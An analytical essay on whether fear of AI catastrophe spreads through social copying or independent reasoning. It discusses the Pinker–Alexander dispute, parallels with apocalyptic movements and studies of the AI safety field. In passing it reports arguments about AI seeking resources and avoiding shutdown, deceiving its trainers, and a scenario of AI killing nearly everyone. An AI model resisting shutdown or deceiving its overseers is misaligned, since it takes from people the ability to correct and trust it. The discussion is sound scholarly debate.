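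Suppose that people who assess AI risk independently come to believe in it with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't. These figures are made up to illustrate the method. Learning that one such person believes multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Now suppose that half the group are copiers, who believe whether or not the risk is real. The chance that a randomly chosen member believes is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 if the risk is real, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 if it isn't. Learning that this member believes multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33. If nine in ten are copiers, the two chances are 0.96 and 0.92, and the multiplier is about 1.04.

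An outsider who thought the risk had a 10% chance of being real would raise that to 25% on meeting a believer from a group without copiers, to 13% if half the group were copiers, and to 10.4% if nine in ten were. Knowing the size of the majority would hardly help the outsider judge the risk either. In a group of 100 with 90 copiers, an average of 96 people would believe if the risk were real and 92 if it were not, which would look almost identical from outside.

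Even if everyone had copied the belief, the multiplier would be 1 and the outsider's estimate would stay at 10%, because copying only makes a belief uninformative. The multiplier could drop below 1 only if people were more likely to believe in the danger when it was not real. Some processes do work like that. For example, a broker who earns a bonus for getting rid of bad shares gives his clients a reason to avoid whatever he recommends.

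Finding out about the copying can still be a good reason to become less worried. Someone might raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25% because they think a believer assessed it independently. If they then learn that nine in ten of the group are copiers, they should go back almost to 10%. They have lost a reason for belief, which can feel like gaining a reason for disbelief. The difference matters most to people who never relied on the group's agreement, because the discovery gives them no reason to change their minds.

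The example also assumes, harshly, that copiers would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Someone who copies a single careful assessor will be right exactly as often as that assessor. An outsider who meets only the copier should multiply the odds by 3, then leave them unchanged on meeting the assessor, whose opinion is already counted. This copier's belief is redundant but as reliable as the assessor's, so it satisfies the first premise of the debunking argument but not the second.

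Copying by others doesn't weaken the evidence from a dissenter. In this example every copier believes, so anyone who doesn't must have assessed the risk independently. Independent assessors are unconvinced with probability 0.4 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it isn't, so one dissenter halves the odds that the risk is real, even in a group where nine in ten copy. An outsider who suspects a lot of copying in Berkeley should therefore give particular weight to community members there who studied the arguments and rejected them, as long as they aren't contrarians who would reject anything popular.

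The social origins of a belief don't affect the arguments for it. A man who joined the field to impress a girlfriend may still find a real flaw in a company's safety test, and other people can check the flaw without knowing why he joined.

### The same test for skeptics

Groups that dismiss the danger can contain copiers too. If those copiers disbelieve either way, the same figures give the right-hand column below.

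| Share of copiers in the group | Multiplier for one believer in a worried group | Multiplier for one skeptic in a dismissive group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 |
| Half | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Nine in ten | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Social contact can shape skeptics' views too. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania writes that he knew two of the "smartest anti-doomers alive", Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, before he began looking into AI risk, and that conversations with them changed his views considerably. A critic could call this contagion, much as skeptics do when they describe Berkeley. But Hanania also published his exchange with Pinker, so readers can judge whether the arguments should have changed his mind. Worried writers on LessWrong can likewise ask readers to judge their arguments on the merits.

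People often dismiss what others say by calling them biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how often this can help someone rationally keep a belief that others dispute. As his title suggests, people who accuse others of a bias should look for the same bias in themselves. An investor who says that worried researchers depend on their friends' approval should ask what his own friends would think if he called for a pause in AI development.

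### Pinker and Alexander

The dispute between Pinker and Alexander in the autumn of 2026 included both arguments about AI and complaints about judging beliefs by their origin. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had said, or promoted others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. He also accused Pinker of suggesting that nobody should trust these people because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Both are debunking claims, since they explain the fear by who holds it.

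In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published six days later, Pinker (2026) said he was puzzled by the accusation. He apologised for any inadvertent offence but maintained that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, and argued that rationalists should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. The distinction is reasonable but doesn't quite answer Alexander's complaint. The claim that people fear AI because they are male explains why people hold the idea, rather than criticising the idea or insulting one person. Readers may take that explanation as a reason not to consider the idea at all.

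Pinker had combined the two kinds of criticism before. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. The mention of membership concerns social origin. The habit he described is a fault of reasoning, in which people start with a few assumptions and extend an abstract argument by adding one dubious assumption after another.

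Anyone can check that criticism without knowing who belongs to the group. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33%. Scenarios with many steps are therefore less likely than they sound. But the calculation covers only one route to disaster, and if there are several, the total chance is higher than the chance of any one of them. Few people would find 33% reassuring, either. Pinker says Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, so 33% is about the top of that range.

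On intelligence, Alexander responded with evidence about AI performance. He recalled a 2022 debate about models that could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. He had predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and later ones did. He answered Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity by arguing that abilities tend to rise together in humans, other animals and AI models. By his account, research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark. He also mentioned a parody paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions.

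A common factor shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it doesn't show how far they can improve. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to expect this just below human ability. Pinker has changed his view a little. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, which summarizes his September letter, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. The models' performance is relevant to that concession in a way that Alexander's friendships are not.

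Pinker's other main objection, as reported by IT之家, is that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He had made the point before. A comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 exchange, quotes his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" and objects that he had misunderstood the other side. People worried about AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. An AI could therefore seek control without desiring power. Pinker's objection has more force on the question of whether real systems would pursue their goals so relentlessly.

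The comment also suggests that Pinker may never have read about instrumental convergence. Even if that were true, it would explain the origin of a skeptic's belief without showing that the belief was wrong.

Pinker's November reply opens by quoting *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025. Pinker notes that its authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later, and that 2027 was then only about six weeks away. In the passage he quotes, however, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so no one will be able to tell by the end of 2027 whether the scenario's ending was right. People on both sides could still check by then whether AI was advancing as quickly as the authors expected.

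### Marshall's distrust of the movement

Marshall distrusts the worried communities at least as much as Pinker does. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he observes that the people building AI and the people alarmed by it come from the same circles. According to IT之家's summary, Pinker's September letter similarly notes that many of the people driving the race to release new models came from the group that had been warning about the risks. Membership in these circles therefore can't by itself explain why some of these people build AI and others want to stop it, though it might explain their shared belief that AI will become enormously powerful.

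Marshall refuses to infer from the movement's absurdity that AI is safe, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. If he thinks its members have poor judgement, he should give their agreement little weight and stay close to the estimate he would have made without them. That might be 1% or 30%, depending on what else he knows. Someone who rejects the doomsday scenarios can still have serious concerns about AI. Pinker's list of serious risks, for example, includes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, according to IT之家.

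The essayist in Prospect, who wanted more scrutiny of where the September warnings came from, gives origin a larger role and holds that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. That scrutiny is fair when a claim rests on authority. Viewers who believe a researcher because of his job have good reason to ask how he formed his opinion and whether he is in a position to know. But once he offers evidence that others can examine, someone has to examine it, and better explaining how the industry cultivated its reputation is no substitute. Marshall says he isn't qualified to settle the question himself, so he looks for people who are knowledgeable and sincere, even if they may turn out to be wrong.

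## Comparisons with apocalyptic religion

Sincere people have often expected the end of the world. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, mentions peasants in medieval France who abandoned their farms to follow self-appointed prophets. Writers have compared expectations about AI to such movements since at least 2008, and political opponents of the AI safety field now shorten the comparison to "doomer cult". The comparison could support the contagion claim, because few of those peasants can have checked the prophecies themselves.

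Scholars call the expectation of a new age millennialism or millenarianism, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, takes a definition from the historian Frederic Baumgartner, for whom millennialism is the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming and will change everything. Millenarianism usually means the more violent version, in which the new age arrives through a catastrophe. Four marks are typical of these movements:

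- Believers expect a total transformation of the world soon.
- They think that a small group knows about it, and often that the group will be spared.
- They expect salvation or ruin, with little in between.
- When a predicted date passes, they set another.

Dorothy Martin's following in Chicago had all four. Martin, a housewife, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. According to *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025), the group waited through several missed pick-ups. Early on the 21st Martin received a new message, which said that the group had spread so much goodness that the flood had been called off.

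### Descent and resemblance

Two beliefs can be alike because one group borrowed ideas from the other, and a historian can then name the books, meetings and people that passed them on. They can also be alike by coincidence, or because people in similar situations came to similar ideas. Only evidence of borrowing bears directly on how a belief spread.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil carry on Jewish and Christian traditions about a corrupt present, a perfect world to come and new bodies for the people who live in it. Thelot quotes an earlier article by Geraci on the "fantastic paradise" that the two men imagine. People who grow up in a Christian culture could well absorb such a story without reading Revelation. But nearly everyone in that culture absorbs it, including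 the skeptics, so the story can't explain why some people came to fear AI and others didn't. Moravec and Kurzweil were also optimistic about what the machines would bring.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both people who fear AI and people who long for it. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on her fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence. In another article she interpreted Roko's Basilisk as implicit religion and compared it with Pascal's wager. The Basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Her work shows that some people experience these ideas much as others experience religious ones, but this resemblance could arise however they came to believe them.

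The strongest case for descent comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence, and cosmists, like Extropians, look forward to settling space and becoming something other than human. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build human-level AI. Some of the links are documented. Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' mailing list before he founded LessWrong, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

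These links are good evidence for the exposure thesis, since they show which network carried the early arguments. But they lead back to futurists and eugenicists, not to a church. Torres's separate claim that the result is "a new, secular religion" rests on resemblance. The shared ancestry can't explain why some people fear AI and others welcome it, and neither can membership of the Bay Area circles. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen, an investor whom Gebru and Torres place in the same family, holds that delay will cause deaths. An effective altruist can also find the arguments about AI convincing without wanting to live forever or settle space.

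Hughes, a sociologist, compares types of belief and does not trace a line of influence. He finds the millennial impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed the authority of science or the people instead of prophecy, so the comparison can apply to secular movements too. But Hughes thinks that millennial habits of mind can make people underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them, and can make them fatalistic about prevention. An investor who is sure that AI will bring abundance may therefore have the same problem as a researcher who is sure that it will bring death. Hughes wants people to learn about these biases so that they can separate sound estimates of risk from the habits of mind that accompany them. *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (Hughes, 2008), a talk at a conference on global catastrophic risks, covered the same theme. He also made this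 case in a book that Bostrom co-edited, six years before *Superintelligence*, so people who studied these risks heard the criticism early and in their own publications.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison much more bluntly in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asks his audience to imagine visitors in odd robes who argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener can take the inside view and weigh their arguments, or take the outside view, notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski finds similar warning signs among people who fear AI: astronomical stakes, a demand to act now, appeals for money, and a machine with the powers of God. He counts four ways believers expect superintelligence to make them immortal. He says such arguments are hard to dislodge once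 they engage people's religious instincts.

That last remark is a claim about causes, and Cegłowski's only evidence for it is the likeness itself. His opening story also shows why the outside view isn't enough by itself. Before the first atomic test, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The question was as apocalyptic as anything in Bostrom's book, but physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do an equally trustworthy calculation for superintelligent AI, which leaves more room for both fear and doubt. Cegłowski also argues from the inside view. He points out that the physicist Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier,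 and that a machine that had to persuade people to do what it wanted might fare no better.

Thelot draws the most detailed comparison, using a template with six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of troubles, and the researcher who makes the machine safe is the rescuer. He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But his template also fits a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit most of the stages too, and a government would be wrong to ignore it for that reason.

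### Testing the marks

Many worried researchers do expect a total transformation soon. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median estimates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032, according to Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. But Martin presented the flood as a certainty, whereas Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which still lets him think that humanity will probably survive the decade. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, deliberately gives no dates.

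Landau-Taylor argues that forecasters feed unfounded assumptions into elaborate models, and that underneath is a shared feeling that the end is near. He cites a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the world, in which she described her central assumption as a "relatively unrealistic path", which she chose because it was simpler to analyse. Her admission lets readers discount the result, but it also supports his complaint, because people who repeat a date seldom repeat the assumption behind it.

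The comparison partly holds for another feature of apocalyptic religion, a small group who believe they know the truth. Marshall's "niche community" thought for years that it saw a danger most people missed, and Cegłowski complains of a "comic-book ethics" in which a few lone heroes save the world. In a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it, because people everywhere favour insiders over outsiders. A few splinter groups on the edge of the rationalist community later became abusive. On Yudkowsky's account, a good cause doesn't protect a group from becoming cultish, so a group's cultishness is poor evidence that its cause is bad.

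Unlike Martin's followers, AI researchers who think a misaligned machine would kill everyone expect to die with the people who ignored the warning. Charles Laughead, Martin's most active follower, told visiting teenagers that they were among the only 144,000 people who would be saved. Martin's promise of rescue by flying saucer gave listeners a selfish reason to believe her. Fear of AI can also bring personal benefits, such as status and friends, and these may be reason enough for some people.

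"Salvation or ruin" describes Yudkowsky's position well. As Landau-Taylor summarises it, a superintelligent machine will exterminate humanity by default, unless researchers align its goals exactly on the first attempt, in which case it creates a permanent utopia. Others in the field also worry about outcomes between these extremes, and some want only better engineering or stricter liability. The larger difference from Christian apocalypticism is that worried researchers believe a catastrophe would put paradise permanently out of reach, and they campaign to prevent it. This is nearly the opposite of Thelot's claim that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Landau-Taylor, who is critical of the researchers' forecasts, considers Christian millenarianism only a loose match because its believers looked forward to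 a utopia that Christ would bring, while modern people fear destruction by their own machines.

Both apocalyptic groups and AI forecasters have revised their dates. Balch studied a Baha'i sect whose leader, Leland Jensen, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, follows the Jehovah's Witnesses' calculations through four periods, including a change of chronology in 1935. AI forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040, and in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, pushed his back to around 2030. A prophet whose deadline has just passed can only move it later. Forecasters who bring dates forward, or change them before any deadline arrives, must be responding to something other than a missed deadline. The cause may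 be new evidence or the mood among their colleagues, and a dated record of their stated reasons for each change would help to tell which.

Many warnings about AI are also conditional, describing what will happen if companies build superintelligent machines before anyone knows how to control them. If no disaster comes, the forecaster can say that the condition was not met or that the warning worked, and never has to admit a mistake. Martin's group explained the missing flood in much the same way. But governments routinely issue conditional warnings about bridges and vaccines, and nobody thinks those are mystical. A bridge warning is useful when engineers can inspect the bridge before it falls. Similarly, a warning about AI deserves more trust if the forecaster names something that should happen before the disaster, such as a model resisting shutdown in a test, and says what result would count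 against the warning.

### A century of failed forecasts

Landau-Taylor's main comparison in Palladium is with earlier fears about technology. He finds no popular fear of technological doom in the 1770s, or in the 1860s, when trains and mass production were changing daily life. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public barely noticed. If a Christian upbringing were enough to make people fear technological doom, that fear should have been widespread in Victorian Britain. He dates the first popular wave to the aftermath of the First World War. In a British parliamentary debate in 1932, Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, warned that unrestrained air warfare would wipe out civilisation, and the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin made a similar prediction in a famous speech.

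After 1945, people feared a world poisoned by fallout, then mass famine, exhausted resources and pollution, and in the 1980s nuclear winter and a climate too hot for human life. Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe an extreme case that is logically possible. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which they openly admit. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the picture without the caveats, while the experts' names keep it respectable. The public waits about twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the argument.

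This account attributes belief to deference, which is plausible for people who know about AI risk only from headlines. It explains less about the researchers who first made the arguments, some of whom, he says, came to believe partly for ideological and psychological reasons. He supports the account with a series of stories and does not measure who influenced whom. Its forecast will also take time to test. Yudkowsky's warnings are about twenty years old and have gained followers, but the wider public took up the fear only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so on this theory the public's fear should fade in the 2040s.

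Warnings about nuclear war resembled warnings about AI. Scientists who had built the weapon said that it could end civilisation, called for international control, and in 1947 published a Doomsday Clock set at seven minutes to midnight. The absence of a nuclear war since then is weak evidence that they were wrong. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding it from 1947 to 2026. Landau-Taylor also dismisses nuclear winter too confidently, since some climate scientists still publish models in which soot from burning cities causes worldwide famine.

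Other predictions on his list are hard to judge as right or wrong. Baldwin was right that aircraft would destroy cities but wrong that European civilisation would be destroyed too. Rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers in the 1970s because their governments required it, partly in response to public alarm. It is hard to tell from the record whether a warning helped to avert a disaster or the disaster was never going to happen.

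The choice of comparison also changes the odds enormously. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Landau-Taylor describes roughly seven popular fears before AI: modern war, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. None of them has destroyed civilisation, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next fear a 1/9 chance of doing so, or about 11%. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse, most of them religious. With that list, the estimate falls below 0.5%. Both figures are crude, because the rule assumes that every probability of catastrophe was equally likely at the start, which pushes the estimates up, and because some of the seven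 dangers have not gone away. But a critic who puts AI among the religious prophecies gets a risk more than twenty times smaller than one who puts it among the technological fears. Someone worried about AI might instead compare humans with species that met a more capable competitor, and get a much higher estimate.

Another problem with counting failed apocalypses is that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The record of such predictions would therefore show only failures, however dangerous the world had been. This matters less for predictions that civilisation would collapse, since survivors could record that. Landau-Taylor himself concludes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on a complete argument, and Alexander could agree with him on that.

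### What happened to Dorothy Martin's group

Critics who expect worried researchers to cling to their beliefs whatever happens often rely on *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book that made Martin's group famous. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover. They reported that its members shunned publicity before the predicted flood, but believed more firmly and began to seek converts after it failed to come. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts, which people can relieve by persuading others to share the belief. Later scholars of religion repeated the story, including Dawson (1999), who describes a faithful core that redoubled its efforts to convince others. On this theory, each failed forecast about AI should produce more alarm and recruitment.

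Kelly compared the book with newly unsealed notes in Festinger's papers and concluded that its central claims were false. Martin's group had sought converts for months before the predicted flood. Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine printed his letter that September, although the book says nobody printed it. The psychologists also seem to have counted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her prediction to a man selling cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book cites this as an example of how hard the group was recruiting.

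The researchers influenced the group they had come to observe. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was the favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken pleaded for help with his doubts, Laughead gave a passionate speech about keeping the faith. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that the flood had been called off, which became the book's main example of belief surviving failure. Kelly finds that she later recanted and the group dissolved.

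Studies of other groups also fit the theory badly. According to Kelly, researchers who watched a Pentecostal group after a predicted apocalypse did not happen saw no burst of recruitment, and two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the wider view that religious groups usually survive such failures. Surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that broke up, so scholars have probably overestimated how many survive. Of the five groups listed as survivors in one influential review, two had fallen apart immediately and a third had lost many members.

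A failed prophecy doesn't always end a movement. Jensen's sect lost members and enthusiasm after its first missed date, but he kept setting new dates for years, and the Jehovah's Witnesses still have millions of members. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to come. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy. Gulyas also thinks that the idea of cognitive dissonance survives the flaws in this study. But *When Replication Fails* discusses the largest attempt to reproduce one of the standard laboratory experiments on dissonance, in which 'induced compliance' gets people to act against their own views. The attempt failed, perhaps because participants did not feel that they had a free choice.

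In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the archival findings, one reader points out that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their theory better than Martin did, because they saw their own prediction fail, misreported the evidence and campaigned successfully for the theory. Their book is a poor basis for predicting that people who fear AI will become more convinced each time a predicted date passes. Gulyas's distinction suggests it would be more useful to watch whether people drop a particular forecast, such as the one in *AI 2027*, but keep their general belief that AI is dangerous, as Martin kept her belief in extraterrestrials. They might have good reason to do so if the forecast was wrong only about the speed of AI progress.

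## Ethnographic and citation-network studies of the AI safety field

Festinger and his colleagues misreported what they saw, but they were present when the prophecy failed. Academics who study the AI safety field have mostly relied on its websites, job boards and publications rather than direct observation. They have identified many ways a belief could pass from one person to another, but they have not recorded what anyone believed before and after being exposed to it in one of these ways.

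### One community, four sites

The most detailed account is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. It describes the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The term isn't a criticism in itself, since particle physicists would also qualify. The paper makes the stronger claim that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and threats to human survival have merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

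On the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*), Ahmed said that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, which collapsed with his company in 2022. They looked at who did AI safety work and what those people had studied and read. Many came from computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and they drew on the same short list of books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A study that starts from one funder's grants is likely to find a community held together by grants. Receiving a grant also doesn't prove belief in AI catastrophe. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and considered it an ordinary grant.

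The paper analyses four settings where the community forms and passes on its ideas. The first is web forums and career advice, and Ahmed's main example is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. It ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address each one. For years it told readers that AI safety was neglected. Someone can defer to the ranking and take a job at an AI company without ever assessing the danger. But people who browse AI safety jobs may well have come to the site because they were already worried, in which case it did not persuade them.

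People who enter the field also have a motive to bring in others. *Now What*, an essay by an insider, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument": anyone who recruits two people like themselves achieves more than they could alone. The essay points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the research.

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of AI risk discussions on LessWrong, reports that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and that users' votes count for more if they have earned more votes in the past. Established members therefore have extra influence over what newcomers read. This would spread worry if they voted for conclusions they agreed with, but a good skeptical post could also do well if they voted for careful argument, as the site's rules intend.

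The second site is forecasting. Ahmed told Overthink that the field has its own polling organisations, which produce figures for how many people expect AI to kill everyone and pass them to journalists and policymakers. Readers who see only the percentage can't tell how the pollsters obtained it. Forecasts of imminent danger may also discourage people from checking them. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the field as propped up by a "spiral of reproduced urgency". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, similarly says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. If many people reason this way, each new forecast will rest more heavily on earlier ones that nobody has examined. But an accurate forecast of imminent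 danger would also make people hurry.

The third site is research papers. People post work without peer review and others quickly build on it, so an assumption in one paper can become the starting point for many later ones. The shared-error test could show how often this happens.

The fourth site is prize competitions, which let a funder direct many people's attention to a question by offering money for essays on it. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* of 2023 paid $225,000 for six essays that might influence the funder's views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest drew attention to these questions, but it didn't reward only alarming answers. One winning essay argued that AI systems were very unlikely to end up deceiving their trainers by default, and another that systems trained to imitate people were probably safe. Critics who say that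 donors buy agreement need to explain why this funder gave prizes to essays that disagreed with it.

Ahmed's encounters with members of the community are at least as informative as her map of its institutions. She told Hendrix that people wearing effective altruist merchandise would say they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. This suggests that friendship can draw people in before they believe. It also shows that some people enjoy the company and keep their doubts, which counts against a strong version of the contagion claim.

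Ahmed also told Overthink that many skeptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. They had known the worried community for some time and changed their minds only after seeing a new system. By the timing test, that would count towards shared reasoning. But the release, which Ahmed calls a marketing stunt, also set off alarming news coverage that might have influenced them.

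The paper's clearest example of transmission is the hypothetical one it opens with, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, goes to work on language models and later realises how much one community has shaped her life. Ahmed and her colleagues say this approximates a real path. But the student joins the group to find like-minded people, so homophily could explain her beliefs as easily as persuasion could.

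Interviews could help to separate the two. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, the team also studied the working practices of people in AI alignment. Ahmed says they asked alignment researchers what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts in the field to answer from their own understanding and not to defer to others. That instruction makes the answers more useful for the reasons test, but even those who try hard to follow it may not remember which of their views came from other people.

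### Who writes papers with whom

Several writers have counted publications instead. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers. They presented the study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model classified as relevant. Each paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. For example, a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. A score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. The researchers scored each author the same way, using all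 of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller measure homophily as the share of co-author ties that join two people in the same camp. They find that 83.1% of ties do, and describe this figure as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. If the ties had formed at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

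That description is hard to reconcile with the table, where half of the repeat authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are within their own camp. The three percentages are consistent if, of every 1,000 ties, 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the camps. That leaves no ties for a separate mixed group. But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. The 169 crossing ties must therefore involve mixed authors who were counted in one camp or the other.

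The 83.1% figure shows that co-authors usually lean the same way, but part of this is automatic, because writing a paper together moves both people's scores in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't remove the problem, since a shuffled label no longer depends on the author's own papers. A fairer measure would score each pair of co-authors only on papers they wrote without each other.

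Roytburg and Miller also conclude that very few people connect the two fields. They find the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and report that 58.0% of these chains pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. The figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the ordinary structure of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people link everyone else. The share of pairs connected within five steps is better evidence of a gap. It is about 17% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

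Even a perfect measure of the gap would provide little evidence of who caught a belief from whom. People who work closely together have many chances to copy one another, but in a young speciality they also have few other people to work with. Ethics researchers keep to their own camp nearly as much as safety researchers do, and slightly more once Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors from the network, so if inward-looking co-authorship were evidence of copying, it would count against both camps. The scores also reflect what people research rather than what they believe. Roytburg and Miller include making systems robust to unfamiliar data in AI safety, and an engineer can work on that without any opinion about extinction.

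In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified papers by source rather than by wording. They compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, from 35 organisations and from some individual researchers. Like Roytburg and Miller, they found two distinct literatures. Ethics papers deal more with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers focus mostly on anticipating the risks of more capable systems. Both raise concerns about opaque systems, irreproducible research and weak governance.

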